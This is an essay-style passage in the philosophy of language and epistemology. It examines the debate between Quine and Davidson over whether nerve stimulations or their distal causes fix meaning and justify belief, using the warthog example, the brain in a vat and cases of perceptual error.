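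The six-receptor example supports his point. Receptor 1 in the interpreter and receptor 1 in the speaker are different cells in different bodies, and only the numbering makes {1, 2, 5} look like one set that occurs in both. If someone renumbers the speaker's receptors, exchanging 1 with 4 and 5 with 6, his warthog firing becomes {2, 4, 6} and his rabbit firing becomes {1, 2, 5}, so both match the interpreter's. The proximal rule now translates "Gavagai" as "Warthog," though neither the speaker nor the animals have changed. The swap of firing patterns between the two men is more than a result of the numbering only if something, such as place on the retina, makes a given cell in one man the counterpart of a given cell in the other. Quine rejected the assumption of such a match between individual nerve endings, called receptor homology, in "Propositional Objects."

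Davidson's warthog example works only against a theory that locates the stimulus at the nerves and also matches the nerves of different people. Taking the stimulus to be light, as parts of *Word and Object* do, would allow two people to share a stimulus, but it would not save the example. A warthog sends much the same light to everyone who stands in the same place, however their nerves are arranged, so the speaker would be receiving the light that comes from a warthog, not the light that comes from a rabbit.

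Quine came close to that theory in the 1960s but had given it up by the time Davidson presented the warthog example in 1988. The two had argued over these questions for several days at the closed Stanford conference in 1986. Pearson (2022), in *Writing Conversationalists into History*, quotes Quine's later comment that he "came away cleansed of any lingering thoughts of shared stimulus meanings."

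Bergström's reply does not apply to another of Davidson's cases. In *The Davidson–Quine Dispute on Meaning and Knowledge*, Marvan (2007) recalls Davidson's remark about a person who wears reversing goggles. Her stimulations differ greatly from those of people around her, yet once she gets used to the goggles she can talk with them as before. Marvan uses this to show that people can agree in meaning while their stimulations differ. The case also shows that one person can mean the same thing at two times while her stimulations differ.

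Suppose that the goggles exchange left and right. A rabbit on her left now triggers the receptors that a rabbit on her right used to trigger. After some practice she again says "The rabbit is on the left" when it is on the left. The stimulus meaning of the sentence has changed for her, and we can tell this without comparing two people's nerves, because the receptors are hers throughout. Bergström holds that the proximal test works for one person over time, so that a sentence keeps its meaning for that person if and only if it keeps its stimulus meaning. By that test, "left" has changed its meaning for her. Few people would accept this, since she has practised until she could again use the word as everyone else does.

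### Bergström's account of shared meaning

If two people cannot share a stimulus meaning, a proximal theorist needs another way to explain how they can mean the same thing. Bergström suggests that a sentence's stimulus meaning determines its meaning but is not identical to it. On this view, the meaning is the speaker's disposition to agree or disagree with the sentence on various occasions. Two people with different nerves can have the same disposition, just as two clocks with different works can keep the same time, and the sentence then means the same for both.

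For foreign languages, Bergström proposes that "Gavagai" means the same as "That's a rabbit" if the two sentences would have the same stimulus meaning for the linguist once he spoke the foreign language fluently. This avoids comparing different people's nerves, because both sentences are tested in one person. It also gives the right result for the warthog. A linguist who learned to use "Gavagai" as the local speaker does would say it when warthogs passed. His receptors would then be firing as {2, 4, 6}, the same set that prompts him to say "Warthog," so he would translate "Gavagai" as "Warthog."

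The proposal also deals with an objection from Dagfinn Føllesdal, a Norwegian philosopher who took part in the Stanford conference. Føllesdal pointed out that he cannot observe other people's sensory stimuli and has never observed his own, and he asked how he could compare the two, as Quine seemed to require. Bergström's linguist only has to learn the language, which people do without comparing stimuli or knowing anything about nerve endings.

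Even so, the linguist learns when to say "Gavagai" by trying it in front of various animals and seeing whether the local speaker approves. Bergström allows that the linguist might have to mention such distal stimuli to support his translation, but thinks this is consistent with a proximal theory, because the evidence for a translation need not be what makes it correct.

### A distal theory in disguise

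Davidson had foreseen that someone might try to repair the proximal theory by allowing for differences between people's nerves. The repaired theory would pair each pattern of stimulation in one speaker with a pattern in the other that need not be the same, depending on how each nervous system is arranged.

In the six-receptor example, the repair is a key that pairs the interpreter's {1, 2, 5} with the speaker's {2, 4, 6}, and the interpreter's {2, 4, 6} with the speaker's {1, 2, 5}. Anyone who uses it will correctly translate "Gavagai" as "Warthog." Davidson objected that we know which patterns to pair only because a rabbit causes both patterns in the first pair and a warthog causes both in the second. He argued that the patterns will lead two people to agree to matching sentences only if the same outside events cause the patterns. He concluded that the repaired theory would be "a distal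 theory in transparent disguise."

Other ways of finding a key fail here. Pairing receptors by their position in the body gives the wrong key, the one that produced "Rabbit". Pairing patterns by the sentences they prompt requires a translation of those sentences, which the key was supposed to provide. Comparing one person's patterns with each other doesn't help either, because {1, 2, 5} and {2, 4, 6} have the same number of members and share only receptor 2, so exchanging them leaves all such relations unchanged. Real nervous systems have many more patterns, and the relations among them might rule out some keys, but there is no guarantee that only the key that agrees with the animals would remain.

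Bergström proposes, without using a key, that two speakers' sentences mean the same if their stimulus meanings lead them to assent and dissent on the same occasions. He expects Davidson to reply that stimulus meanings are unnecessary in this formula, and that removing them leaves a distal theory. Bergström answers that removing them leaves only the idea that people mean the same when they use their sentences in the same way. This idea is no more distal than proximal, because it mentions neither receptors nor rabbits. A proximal theorist can still say that each person's stimulus meaning determines how that person uses the sentence. Bergström adds that the external causes can vary without any change of meaning, as when somebody makes a mistake.

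This answer is partly successful. One can say "on the same occasions" without naming any object as the cause, which is an advantage with sentences like "It's getting cold," where there is no obvious object to name. But we also need a way to tell when two people are on the same occasion. I take them to be so when they are in the same surroundings and can perceive much the same things. A shared stimulation can't be the test, because on Bergström's view two people never share one. Speaking at the same moment isn't enough either, since one person might be looking at a warthog and the other, two fields away, at a rabbit. Davidson is therefore right that any comparison between two people has to refer to the world around them, although, as Bergström says, what happens in each person's nerves still explains why he says what he says when he does.

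Davidson's alternative also needs more work than the warthog example suggests, because the distal test depends on the word "cause" without explaining it. Burton Dreben, an American philosopher who discussed most of Quine's writings with him before publication, pressed this point at Stanford, in comments that Pearson quotes from the transcript. Davidson's procedure was to notice some books in front of Dreben, hear Dreben say "there are books in front of me," and begin to interpret him. Dreben thought this was fine but didn't tell him very much. He wanted a physical account of how the books were related to each person and to the words each of them spoke, and he did not think Davidson could take the causal relation for granted.

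### Davidson's letter to Dreben

Davidson and Dreben were still arguing about the proximal theory several years later. On January 13, 1993, Davidson faxed Dreben a letter, which Pearson found among Quine's papers. Davidson began by saying he was sorry that Dreben had not got the point, because at Stanford he had thought Dreben understood it.

Davidson wrote that he had never thought or said that Quine took observation sentences to be about patterns of stimulation, nor had he ever said that they were about such patterns. He argued that Quine's observation sentences "weren't necessarily about rabbits either." Quine said they were about rabbits, but anyone who followed "his instructions for determining meaning" would get a different result. Davidson added that he knew Dreben thought everyone else misread Quine, but that Dreben would have a hard time convincing him in this case.

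The letter shows that pointing out that "Gavagai" is about an animal and not about nerve endings does not answer Davidson. This is a common defense of Quine, and Quine used it himself in 1993 when he called his semantics as distal as Davidson's. Davidson agreed that Quine intended this, but complained that Quine's method can give translations that conflict with the intention. In the warthog case, the method pairs "Gavagai" with "Rabbit," although the speaker has only ever said "Gavagai" about warthogs.

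Marvan has a better defense, that Quine never gave the instructions Davidson describes. On his reading, even Quine did not hold that stimulations determine what observation sentences mean. The linguist translates by looking at things everyone can see, and the theorist uses stimulations to explain why the linguist succeeds. George quotes Quine writing much the same late in life, that his interest in nerve endings "concerned not what the translator does or should do, but why it works."

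This fits the field linguist of *Word and Object*, who never examines anyone's nerves, and most of what Quine wrote after the Stanford conference. It fits less well with his 1960 remark about matching stimulations and not animals, or with the 1969 sentence about identical ranges of stimulations. Those passages read like instructions for determining meaning, and George concludes that Quine once held the proximal view and later abandoned it. Judging by these texts, Davidson described Quine's view of the 1960s fairly but underestimated how much it had changed by 1988. Quine did little to correct him. According to Vilardo, Quine's reply to the 1988 paper never directly addressed what determines the meaning of people's words.

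## The brain in a vat: skepticism and whether nerve firings can justify belief

Davidson meant his warthog example to raise a skeptical problem as well as to show a fault in translation. If one speaker can be wrong about every warthog and rabbit he sees and never find out, then on a proximal theory, the rest of us have no assurance that we are doing any better. In the extreme case, the brain in a vat, scientists keep a living brain in a tank and connect its nerves to a computer, which sends the signals the brain would have received from a body walking across a field. It seems to the person that a rabbit is running past, but there is no rabbit or field.

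### Stroud's locked room

Davidson took the worry from Barry Stroud, who had raised it against Quine in 1981. According to Duica's *Quine y Davidson* (2004), Stroud's point is that the proximal theory does not rule out that the world differs greatly from how our sensory impacts and internal makeup lead us to think of it.

In *Naturalized Epistemology*, Stroud (1984) compared our position to that of a man in a locked room who learns about the outside only from television screens. Most people who watch television can judge whether to trust a picture because they already know something about cameras and broadcasting. A man who has spent his whole life in the room has only the pictures, and Stroud concluded that such a man knows nothing about the world outside. If our senses always leave open what the world is like, we are in the same position, since we would have to use our senses to check them.

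Quine seems especially open to this worry because he himself insisted, in a passage Stroud quotes, that there is "a wide gap between our data and our knowledge of the external world." Quine called physical objects "posits," meaning that people assume they exist because this makes the overall account simpler, much as physicists assume molecules. But Stroud points out that a physicist who posits molecules already knows many truths about ordinary things and wants to explain them. Nobody could posit ordinary things on that basis, because those truths already imply that ordinary things exist.

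Quine first responded to skepticism by arguing that doubts about the senses come from science, because science describes how little reaches us through them. He allowed that a skeptic may assume science in order to refute it. Pearson (2011), in *Distinguishing W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson*, explains that Stroud took this approach. Stroud argued that if current science is right, people have only the impacts on their sensory surfaces to go on, and more than one theory of the world would fit those impacts. He concluded that if science is right, nobody knows that it is. Quine replied that to doubt science for this reason is "overreacting."

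### Davidson's argument, step by step

Davidson made the worry part of an argument about meaning. His argument, which he spread over several papers, runs roughly like this:

1. On a proximal theory, the patterns in which a person's receptors fire determine what her observation sentences mean, and they are all the evidence she has about the world.
2. One can describe these patterns without mentioning what causes them, so the same patterns could occur in a very different world.
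3. Suppose that this happens to one speaker, such as the brain in the vat. An interpreter who follows the proximal theory translates her by her stimulations. When the computer sends the signals that normally come from a rabbit, he takes her to believe that there is a rabbit, and she is wrong.
4. She has no way to discover this, because her beliefs agree with every stimulation she receives.
5. The interpreter's beliefs agree with all his stimulations too, and he has no other evidence.
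6. So nothing he has to go on shows that his own view of the world is even roughly right.

Davidson wrote that once the interpreter notices how wrong others are, and why, it is hard to see why he "would not wonder whether he had it right."

Bergström objected to the warthog example that two people never have the same stimulation, because they have different receptors. His objection also applies to step 3, which compares two people's stimulations. But Davidson also gave a version of the argument that involves only one person. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, quotes him as saying that a person's stimulations "could be just as they are and yet the world outside very different." This version compares what fires a person's receptors with what might have fired those same receptors. Neither Bergström's objection nor anything Quine changed after 1986 affects it.

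Davidson thought that Quine had inherited the problem from older philosophers. They had looked for evidence of which each person could be certain, such as how things seem to him, and had cut that evidence off from the outside world to protect its certainty. They then could not use it to justify beliefs about the world. In *Externalisms*, Davidson says that for the theory of knowledge Quine's stimulus meanings "could as well have been classes of sensations." This is unfair to Quine's motives, since he was not looking for certainty, and hardly anyone knows which of his own receptors are firing. But the argument doesn't depend on his motives. It needs only the gap in step 2, which Quine accepted.

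### What a theory requires of the world

Quine did not regard himself as a skeptic. "Things and Their Place in Theories" opens with a passage, reprinted in *Willard V. Quine on External Things*, in which he says that the triggering of receptors is, "first and last," all we have to go on. He adds that this is "not meant as skeptical," because people and their nerve endings are external things, and there is nothing we can be more confident of than at least some external things.

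Later in *Theories and Things* (1981), which contains this essay, Quine answered Stroud's worry directly. Suppose that, without knowing it, we have arrived at a theory that agrees with every possible observation, past and future. Quine asked in what sense the world could then differ from what the theory claims, and answered, "Clearly in none." On his view, a theory needs only a world whose structure produces the stimulations the theory leads us to expect. He thought any more concrete requirement would be empty, because we can always reinterpret the theory as being about other objects, such as rabbit complements, without changing any prediction.

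This is hard to accept at first, because a zoologist who says that there are rabbits in Australia seems to be saying something about Australia, and not just that certain receptors will fire. Burton Dreben drew a distinction that helps when the four philosophers met at Stanford in 1986. According to the transcript that Pearson studied, Quine said that all we claim in our science is that the world fits a certain structure. Dreben corrected him, saying, "Within our science we're saying what is the case." He said that we add that a theory requires nothing of the world beyond the right stimulations only when we step back and talk about science. So Quine can agree that the zoologist is talking about rabbits, since his own point is about how anyone could test what the zoologist says.

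At Stanford, Davidson read out a puzzling passage from Quine's published reply to Stroud, and Dreben said that it was just what Quine had written in *Theories and Things*. When Davidson pointed out that Quine thanked Dreben there, Dreben answered, "Righto, that's why I'm going to defend it all." Dreben recalled telling Quine that he had to answer Stroud and give skepticism some empirical sense. Quine did so by saying that a theory can go wrong in the familiar way, when observations do not turn out as predicted.

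In the 2011 paper, Pearson explains Quine's attitude by imagining three skeptics. The first proposes a rival theory, for instance that a computer produces all our experience. Quine would compare it with ordinary science for simplicity and for how much it disturbs what we already accept, and he expected ordinary science to win. The second, more pessimistic skeptic says current science probably contains mistakes. Quine agreed, but did not think this was a reason to stop believing current science. The third, radical skeptic says reality might be unlike anything that any future science could discover. Quine thought this makes no sense, because "real" is a word of our theory, like "table" and "electron". He wrote that asking what reality is like apart from all human categories is like asking how long the Nile really is, apart from miles or meters.

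How Quine should treat the brain in the vat therefore depends on whether anyone could in principle detect the vat. If someone could, the story is a rival theory, though a poor one. If not, Quine would say the skeptic has stopped using "real" in any way we understand.

### Truth from within science

Bergström defends Quine along similar lines. Davidson asks whether the world is the way we imagine it or whether we only have the impressions we would have if it were. Bergström thinks this question makes sense only if there is a higher authority than science, and Quine denied that there is one. *Quine's Argument from Despair* traces the same denial through most of Quine's career. Quine thought that both the skeptic and the philosopher who hopes to refute the skeptic assume a standpoint independent of science, and that nobody has such a standpoint.

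Bergström then goes further and says that our total theory determines truth itself, not merely our judgments about it, so we cannot be massively mistaken about the world. If this were so, the skeptic would have lost. But it goes beyond what Quine said when Davidson pressed him. Quine replied, in a passage Pearson cites in the 2011 paper, that a person's current theory does not determine what is true. He meant only that we judge truth from within our theory. When scientists give up a claim that everyone believed, they say that it was never true, not that it has become false. Bergström himself mentions that he had earlier suggested that Quine's writings support an empiricist theory of truth, and that Quine rejected the suggestion.

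The more modest claim is easier to defend, since anyone who checks a theory against the world has to rely on some theory to do so. But it shows only that the skeptic has not yet given us a particular reason to think our theory wrong, not that the theory is mostly right. Davidson did not think this was enough. In "Externalisms" he wrote that if the world were very different but affected our skins in the same way, then on Quine's view "we would never know it," and he called this a form of skepticism that did not trouble Quine.

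### Would the brain in the vat be wrong?

Greimann denies the assumption made so far that the brain in the vat has false beliefs, just as he denied that Davidson's speaker is wrong about the warthog. On a thoroughly proximal theory, stimulations would make sentences true as well as give them their meaning. When the computer sends the signals that belong to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "There's a rabbit," the sentence is true for the speaker in the vat. Her more theoretical beliefs are also true if the observation sentences that follow from them are. She therefore makes no mistakes, and a proximal theory does not lead to skepticism.

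Greimann thinks it leads to an equally bad problem, the one he found in the warthog case. Whether "There's a rabbit" is true would depend on the speaker alone, just as the truth of "I am hungry" depends on who says it. He concludes that science would then be impossible, because one scientist could never deny what another asserts.

Greimann's objection succeeds against the theory he describes, but to describe it he has to combine Quine's views on truth and evidence. He takes the claim that a theory requires only the right stimulations to mean that stimulations make sentences true. Yet he also quotes Quine's *Philosophy of Logic*: "No sentence is true but reality makes it so." Dreben's distinction allows Quine to hold both claims. Reality makes the zoologist's sentence true, and she has stimulations to test it with. Quine then avoids the objection, but he has to admit that the brain in the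 vat could be wrong.

The answer therefore depends on what fixes the meaning of a sentence and what makes it true. The table compares three accounts of a brain in a vat that accepts "There's a rabbit" because of a signal from the computer.

| Account | What fixes the meaning | What makes the sentence true | Is the brain right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view that Davidson attacks | Stimulations | A rabbit nearby | No |
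| Greimann's thoroughly proximal theory | Stimulations | Stimulations | Yes |
| Davidson's distal theory | The usual causes of assent | The presence of such a cause | It depends on how the brain got there |

### In the vat since birth, or since last night

Davidson explained the last row at Stanford by imagining a brain that has been in a vat from birth, while scientists watch the outside world and feed what they see into the computer. When a rabbit passes the laboratory, the brain receives rabbit signals. Davidson said such a brain is in causal contact with the world and merely has "a certain more complicated perceptual apparatus" than other people. It talks about rabbits and is mostly right about them. He admitted he had no answer for the case of an adult whom scientists kidnap and put into a vat. That person learned the word "rabbit" from rabbits and still means rabbits by it, so when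 the computer makes him think one is running past, he is wrong.

Stroud's locked room supports the opposite conclusion. Stroud thought that a man who has always lived with the screens is worse off than one who enters the room later, because the newcomer brings some knowledge of the world with him. Davidson's brain in a vat is very like Stroud's lifelong prisoner, if the screens show what real cameras record. But Davidson asks what the prisoner's thoughts are about and whether they are mostly true, while Stroud asks whether the prisoner can tell that the pictures are reliable, which he can't do even if they are.

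The kidnapped adult matters because his is the case an ordinary person might worry about. Sosa describes a victim whose brain someone takes over wirelessly while he sleeps. In the morning he believes that he is getting out of bed and that the window is open, but both beliefs are false. He is still right about many other things, such as what rabbits look like and who his parents were. So even if Davidson has proved that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false, that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the window is open.

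It is also doubtful whether Davidson proved that much. According to Sosa, Stroud found two claims in Davidson's work. The weaker is that no interpreter could understand a speaker while finding most of her beliefs false, because interpreting people involves treating them as mostly right. But an interpreter and a speaker might make the same mistakes. The stronger claim is that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false, whatever any interpreter thinks. Stroud believed the weaker claim is enough to block the skeptic, since nobody can consistently think that his own present beliefs are mostly false. Sosa disagrees because, although I can't sensibly say "It's raining, but I don't believe it," I can sensibly say that it might have been raining without my believing it, and likewise that I might be wrong about a great deal.

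Davidson supported the stronger claim by considering how people learn words. In "Externalisms" he describes a teacher who points at fake cows, mistaking them for real ones. For the learner, the first things the teacher points out belong to the meaning of the word, so the learner cannot begin by being wrong about them. Davidson says this is why people cannot be generally mistaken about the features of the world they learned to recognize in this way. Sosa objects that someone might understand "fire" because he is disposed to say it when there is a fire, and that he could in principle have been born with this disposition. He could then have beliefs about fire without ever having encountered it. Davidson later conceded that his argument depended partly "on a view of the way people are."

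### "These notions have exploded"

Dreben did not think Quine needed an answer to every story of this kind. He objected to talk about theories that fit all possible observations, because no working scientist ever has all possible observations. If a skeptic adds that your senses will deceive you forever without your ever knowing it, Dreben said, "we've reached the point where these notions have exploded." People learned to use words like "true" and "deceive" in cases where somebody could eventually find out whether they applied. Beyond such cases we can decide to use the words either way, and Dreben thought the decision made no difference to Quine's account of theory and evidence. Davidson was not satisfied, but Quine liked the suggestion and said our ordinary language is no longer useful when we get "that far out."

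This is a good reply to a story in which nobody could ever discover the truth. It does not apply to the man who comes under wireless control overnight, because the police could find his captors. His neighbors would then say he had been wrong about the window, using "wrong" in its ordinary sense.

Dreben also gave Quine a sharper statement of the skeptic's position, in which two theories in the same language fit all possible observations equally well. One is the theory we hold, and the other contradicts several of its sentences. On the second theory, for instance, Dreben might be the only thinking being and everyone else a puppet. Quine said we cannot refute this, "except that it's not our theory," and that we therefore call it false. He allowed that it might turn out to be as well warranted as ours. Davidson preferred to count equivalent theories as true together. Pearson notes that Quine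 would then have to accept the skeptic's story as true, which gave him another reason to reject the proposal. Davidson did not see this as a problem, because he thought being the only mind was "an unthinkable possibility."

A drawback of Quine's position is that, if the puppet theory could be equally well warranted, the stimulations do not favor our theory over it, even if they justify us in holding ours.

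### The third dogma

Davidson thought that stimulations cannot justify beliefs, because a firing nerve is not the right sort of thing to justify anything. Pearson's 2011 paper quotes him as calling this, rather than skepticism, his "central argument" against empiricism.

The argument grew out of an address from the 1970s in which Davidson attacked what he called the third dogma of empiricism. In 1951 Quine had rejected two others, that a sharp line separates sentences true by meaning alone from sentences true because of facts, and that each meaningful statement translates into statements about immediate experience. The third is the division between a conceptual scheme and its content. The scheme is a language or theory, and the content is some raw material, such as experience or sensory stimulation, that the scheme organizes or has to fit. Davidson argued that to say a theory fits all possible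 experience "adds nothing intelligible to the simple concept of being true." He suspected that without the third dogma, nothing distinctive would be left to call empiricism.

Bergström is unsure whether Quine held the dogma, because he is unsure what it means. If it means only that theories and stimulations exist, Quine plainly accepted it. It is harder to say whether Quine thought that theories "organize" stimulations, in whatever sense Davidson found objectionable. In his 1981 reply, Quine kept empiricism as a theory of evidence, though not of truth, because he thought that without it science would be "solely a quest for internal coherence."

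### Causes and reasons

Davidson replied that a theory of evidence cannot use stimulations either. If someone asks why I think there is a rabbit in the garden, I might say that I saw long ears above the lettuces. That is a reason because, if true, it makes it more likely that there is a rabbit. The firing of receptors 1, 2 and 5 is an event, which is neither true nor false, so it cannot make anything more likely in this way. The belief that those receptors are firing could be a reason, but hardly anybody has such beliefs. Bergström quotes Davidson's conclusion that when an event causes us to believe something, "it is the belief that is properly called the evidence, not the event."

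Davidson accepted that the sense organs are causally necessary for knowledge of the world, and Duica notes that he called this claim "pale empiricism." Duica also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Dirk Koppelberg. When Quine asked how we arrive at our theory of the world from the evidence of our senses, he might have been asking how stimulation causes us to hold the theory, or how it supports the theory. Davidson thought only the question about causes was a good one. Duica thinks Quine was deliberately trying to answer both at once.

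Quine's appeal to science does not settle whether nerve firings can justify belief. Science has found that light and molecules strike our sensory surfaces and that we get information about the world only through these impacts. As Duica points out, it has not found that the impacts are what ultimately validates our beliefs. That is a philosophical claim about the finding, and someone can accept the finding without accepting the claim.

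In the 2011 paper, Pearson describes how Quine would respond. Quine agreed that people appeal to other beliefs when they consciously defend a belief, but he thought that a theory of knowledge that stops there relies too much on introspection and ignores what science can tell us about how beliefs come about. This is a reasonable defense of studying nerves, but it does not answer Davidson's objection, which concerns what can support a belief, not what people notice when they defend one.

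According to *Davidson and Quine's empiricism*, if the stimulations that normally cause a person to accept an observation sentence do not justify her in accepting it, then it is doubtful that observation sentences have the special standing as evidence that is central to every form of empiricism. Davidson accepted this consequence and proposed to give up the distinction between observation sentences and other sentences.

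### Did Quine change his mind?

Roger Gibson, a leading interpreter of Quine, thought that Quine had come around to part of Davidson's view. In a 1988 book, Gibson wrote that for Quine the stimuli connected with an observation sentence are the evidence for it. In 1994 he wrote that on Quine's new view stimulations cause people to accept observation sentences but have no further bearing on whether those sentences are justified.

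Bergström doubts that there was a change. He cites what he calls a fairly recent reply to Davidson, where Quine says that surface irritation is "a basis not for truth but for warranted belief." But this is the 1981 reply about the third dogma, which predates both of Gibson's statements and cannot show what Quine thought in the 1990s. Bergström also quotes a 1993 passage that fits Gibson's view better. In it Quine says that we are not aware of our neural intake and do not deduce anything from it. Instead, we have learned to assent to certain sentences when we receive it, and we use those sentences to test theories. Here the sentences serve as the evidence, and the nerve firings only prompt us to accept them. Still, Quine never explicitly said that stimulations do not justify, and he continued to distinguish warranted belief from truth in *Pursuit of Truth*.

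### Bergström's principle (E)

Bergström also asks whether stimulations *can* justify beliefs, whatever Quine finally thought. He proposes a principle, which he labels (E), and suggests that Quine might accept it and that Davidson certainly would not. According to (E), a person is justified at a given time in assenting to an observation sentence, other things being equal, if

- she is able to use the sentence competently at that time, and
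- she is then receiving a stimulation that belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of the sentence for her.

The principle does not require her to know anything about her receptors, so it avoids the complaint that nobody has beliefs about his own nerve firings. Davidson would still reject the principle because the stimulation is not a belief.

Under (E), the man in the office is justified even though somebody is manipulating his nerve endings by remote control, since he meets both conditions for "It's raining." Bergström then changes the story so that the manipulator acts inside the man's nervous system and leaves the nerve endings alone. The man again comes to believe that it is raining, but without stimulation of the right kind. Bergström says he is not justified, because the interference has taken away his competence with the sentence.

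This verdict does not follow from (E), which gives only a sufficient condition for being justified. It is also unclear that the man has lost his competence, if he would use the sentence correctly as soon as the manipulator stopped. The two cases might seem alike to him, and he could give the same reasons in both. Davidson looks only at the man's other beliefs, so he would have to treat the cases alike. In Bergström's favor, the man was trained to respond to what reaches his nerve endings. In the altered story he isn't responding to anything of that kind, so his training does not support his belief.

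The phrase "other things being equal" also matters. Suppose that a colleague has warned the man about the remote control. He receives the same stimulation and still feels inclined to say that it is raining, but he is no longer justified. Bergström allows that a person can have good theoretical grounds for rejecting an observation sentence that her stimulation would otherwise support. Davidson could reply that the man's justification therefore depends on his other beliefs after all. But a belief that would defeat a justification need not be part of that justification when it is absent, so a man who has heard no warning does not need to believe that nobody is tampering with his nerves in order to be justified.

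(E) gives a sensible answer for the adult who wakes up in the vat. He learned "The window is open" in the normal way and is receiving the stimulation that goes with it, so his belief is justified and he is not to blame for being wrong. The brain that has been in the vat since birth is harder to judge, because it is unclear what, for such a brain, would count as having learned to use a sentence competently.

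This difficulty shows how much (E) depends on competence. A stimulation belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, roughly, because it would prompt the speaker to assent. So the second condition comes close to requiring that she have the sort of stimulation that makes her say yes. Bergström recognizes this, and writes that someone who has learned the sentence properly is justified exactly when she assents to it, other things being equal, and that successful learning consists in this. But she has learned it properly only if she satisfied her teachers, who approved of her assent when they could see that it was raining. The stimulation can justify her today because in the past it usually occurred when there was rain. So although (E) is a proximal principle about what justifies a person at a given moment, it relies on a history that involves rain.

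### Is Davidson left with mere coherence?

If only beliefs can justify beliefs, a person can test a belief only by seeing how well it fits with their other beliefs. Davidson accepted this view, called coherentism, in the 1980s. Quine's fear about internal coherence then seems justified, because a good fairy tale is coherent too. Duica reports a similar complaint from Koppelberg, who thought that Davidson had rejected Quine's compromise in favor of pure coherentism without showing that it was defensible.

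Duica replies that Davidson's coherentism is not pure, because he combines it with a distal account of what beliefs are about. When a rabbit runs past a man, it causes him to believe that a rabbit is running past. An interpreter who sees the rabbit uses it to work out what the man means and believes. The man cannot step outside his beliefs to compare them with the rabbit, but he only has to fit each new belief in with the rest. Unlike the author of a fairy tale, who can leave out whatever doesn't fit, he does not choose which new beliefs he gets. A rabbit running over his foot can make him believe there is a rabbit on the island even if he was sure there were none.

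Duica's reply explains how coherent beliefs can be connected with the world, but not yet why any particular belief is justified. Davidson at first said that anyone who reflects on what a belief is will see that most of his beliefs must be true, and so has a reason to trust them. Sosa finds two problems with this. The presumption that beliefs are mostly true would cover an astrologer's beliefs as well as an astronomer's, so something else would have to explain why the astronomer is better justified. And only people who know and accept Davidson's philosophy would have the reason, which would leave everyone else without an answer to the skeptic.

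Davidson came to agree about the second problem. In a reply to Thomas Nagel, which Sosa quotes, he called his earlier argument a mistake because it seemed to credit with knowledge only those "whose philosophical thinking is correct." He now said that we are justified in taking our perceptual beliefs to be true, even when they are false. Other beliefs are still our only reasons for holding them, but "the underlying source of justification is not itself a reason."

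This brings Davidson much closer to (E) than his earlier remarks suggest. On his later view, the man in the office may well be justified in believing that it is raining, and part of what justifies him is something he could not offer as a reason. Sosa wonders whether Davidson has come to rely on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If he has, the firing of receptors would seem to play a part in justifying perceptual beliefs, since it is a stage in the process that produces them. Davidson could still deny that a nerve firing is a reason without contradicting (E), which does not say that it is one.

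## The watered lawn and the color-reversing glasses: error and the choice among causes

Davidson's distal account ties the meaning of an observation sentence to the outside events that cause people to agree to it. This is straightforward when rain causes people to say "It's raining," but when they say it by mistake, something else is the cause. Bergström gives an example that Dreben suggested to him. On a dry day, a man looks out of the window, sees someone watering the lawn, mistakes the water for rain and says "It's raining." If the cause on each occasion fixed the meaning, his sentence would have meant on this occasion that somebody was watering the lawn, and it would have been true. Plainly he meant that it was raining, and he was wrong. Bergström does not see how a distal theory can account for this.

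On the proximal account, the man's receptors fired in one of the ways that prompt him to assent to "It's raining," and the sentence has the same stimulus meaning for him afterward as before. But, as with the stuffed rabbit, this does not explain why he is wrong. To call him mistaken, Quine has to add that the sentence is about rain.

Føllesdal put the opposite case to Davidson, in which the object is present but the speaker says no (James 2016, *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*). A linguist who suspects that "Gavagai" means "Rabbit" sees a rabbit and asks "Gavagai?" A tree hides the rabbit from the local speaker, who dissents. If the linguist considers only which animals are present, this answer counts against a correct translation. Quine's theory avoids this problem because the speaker's stimulation comes from the tree. According to James, Davidson admitted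 that he had created the problem of error for himself by rejecting proximal stimuli.

### Grass that looks red

The philosopher Folke Tersman suggested another case to Bergström, in which the mistake persists. A man has learned to use "That's red" in the normal way. He then puts on glasses through which green things set off the receptors that red things used to set off, so he now says "That's red" when he looks at grass. The same stimulations prompt the same sentence as before, and only their external causes have changed.

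Bergström says that on the distal theory, the sentence has changed its meaning for this man. We should translate it as "That's green," which makes him right about the grass. On the proximal theory, it still means that something is red, and he now has false beliefs about green things. Bergström finds the proximal interpretation more natural, which seems right for the man's first day in the glasses.

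The two cases fit together, although the woman with the reversing goggles seemed to support the other side. She retrained herself to use words that fit the things around her. The man has not done so yet, but he would presumably take back what he said about the grass if someone told him about the glasses. Both judge whether they were right by the things they were describing.

Bergström also imagines that everyone changes at once and calls green things red. One might say that these things would then be red, because nobody would be left to disagree, or that they would only look red, if science had tied greenness to other properties that they still have. Bergström prefers to say that we would have to revise our theories, because the properties that used to go with green would now go with red. "That's red" would keep its meaning on either account.

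He adds, "in a Quinean spirit," that when the two theories differ over whether a meaning or a belief has changed, no real fact is at issue. Both translators know which things make the man say "red" and which of his receptors fire. One takes his word "red" to mean green and counts him as right, while the other takes it to mean red and counts him as wrong. Both expect the same answer the next time they point at grass and ask him.

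This is plausible so long as the translators have only the one sentence, taken as a whole, which is how Bergström sets up the example. They would have more evidence if they rode in the man's car. Suppose he sees a green traffic light, says "That's red" and brakes. The simplest explanation is that he thinks the light is red. A translator who insists that he means green has to add that he is confused about traffic law. If he said "That's red" and drove on, it would be simpler to translate him as meaning green. Either result would be a reason to prefer one translation, though not proof, because a translator can always make up for an odd translation by giving the speaker odd beliefs. Bergström's claim leaves no room for such reasons once the man's other sentences and actions are considered.

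### What usually causes assent

Davidson (2001) says in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* that the meaning of simple sentences such as "That's a book" depends on "what routinely makes them true," so the cause on a single occasion does not fix it. The man learned "It's raining" in the rain, and rain normally makes him say it, so the afternoon with the hose is an exception. Likewise, the man with the glasses learned to say "That's red" from red things, and they would prompt him to say it again if he took the glasses off. The linguist with the hidden rabbit can work out what "Gavagai" means from the many occasions when nothing blocks the view, and then attribute the odd answer to the tree.

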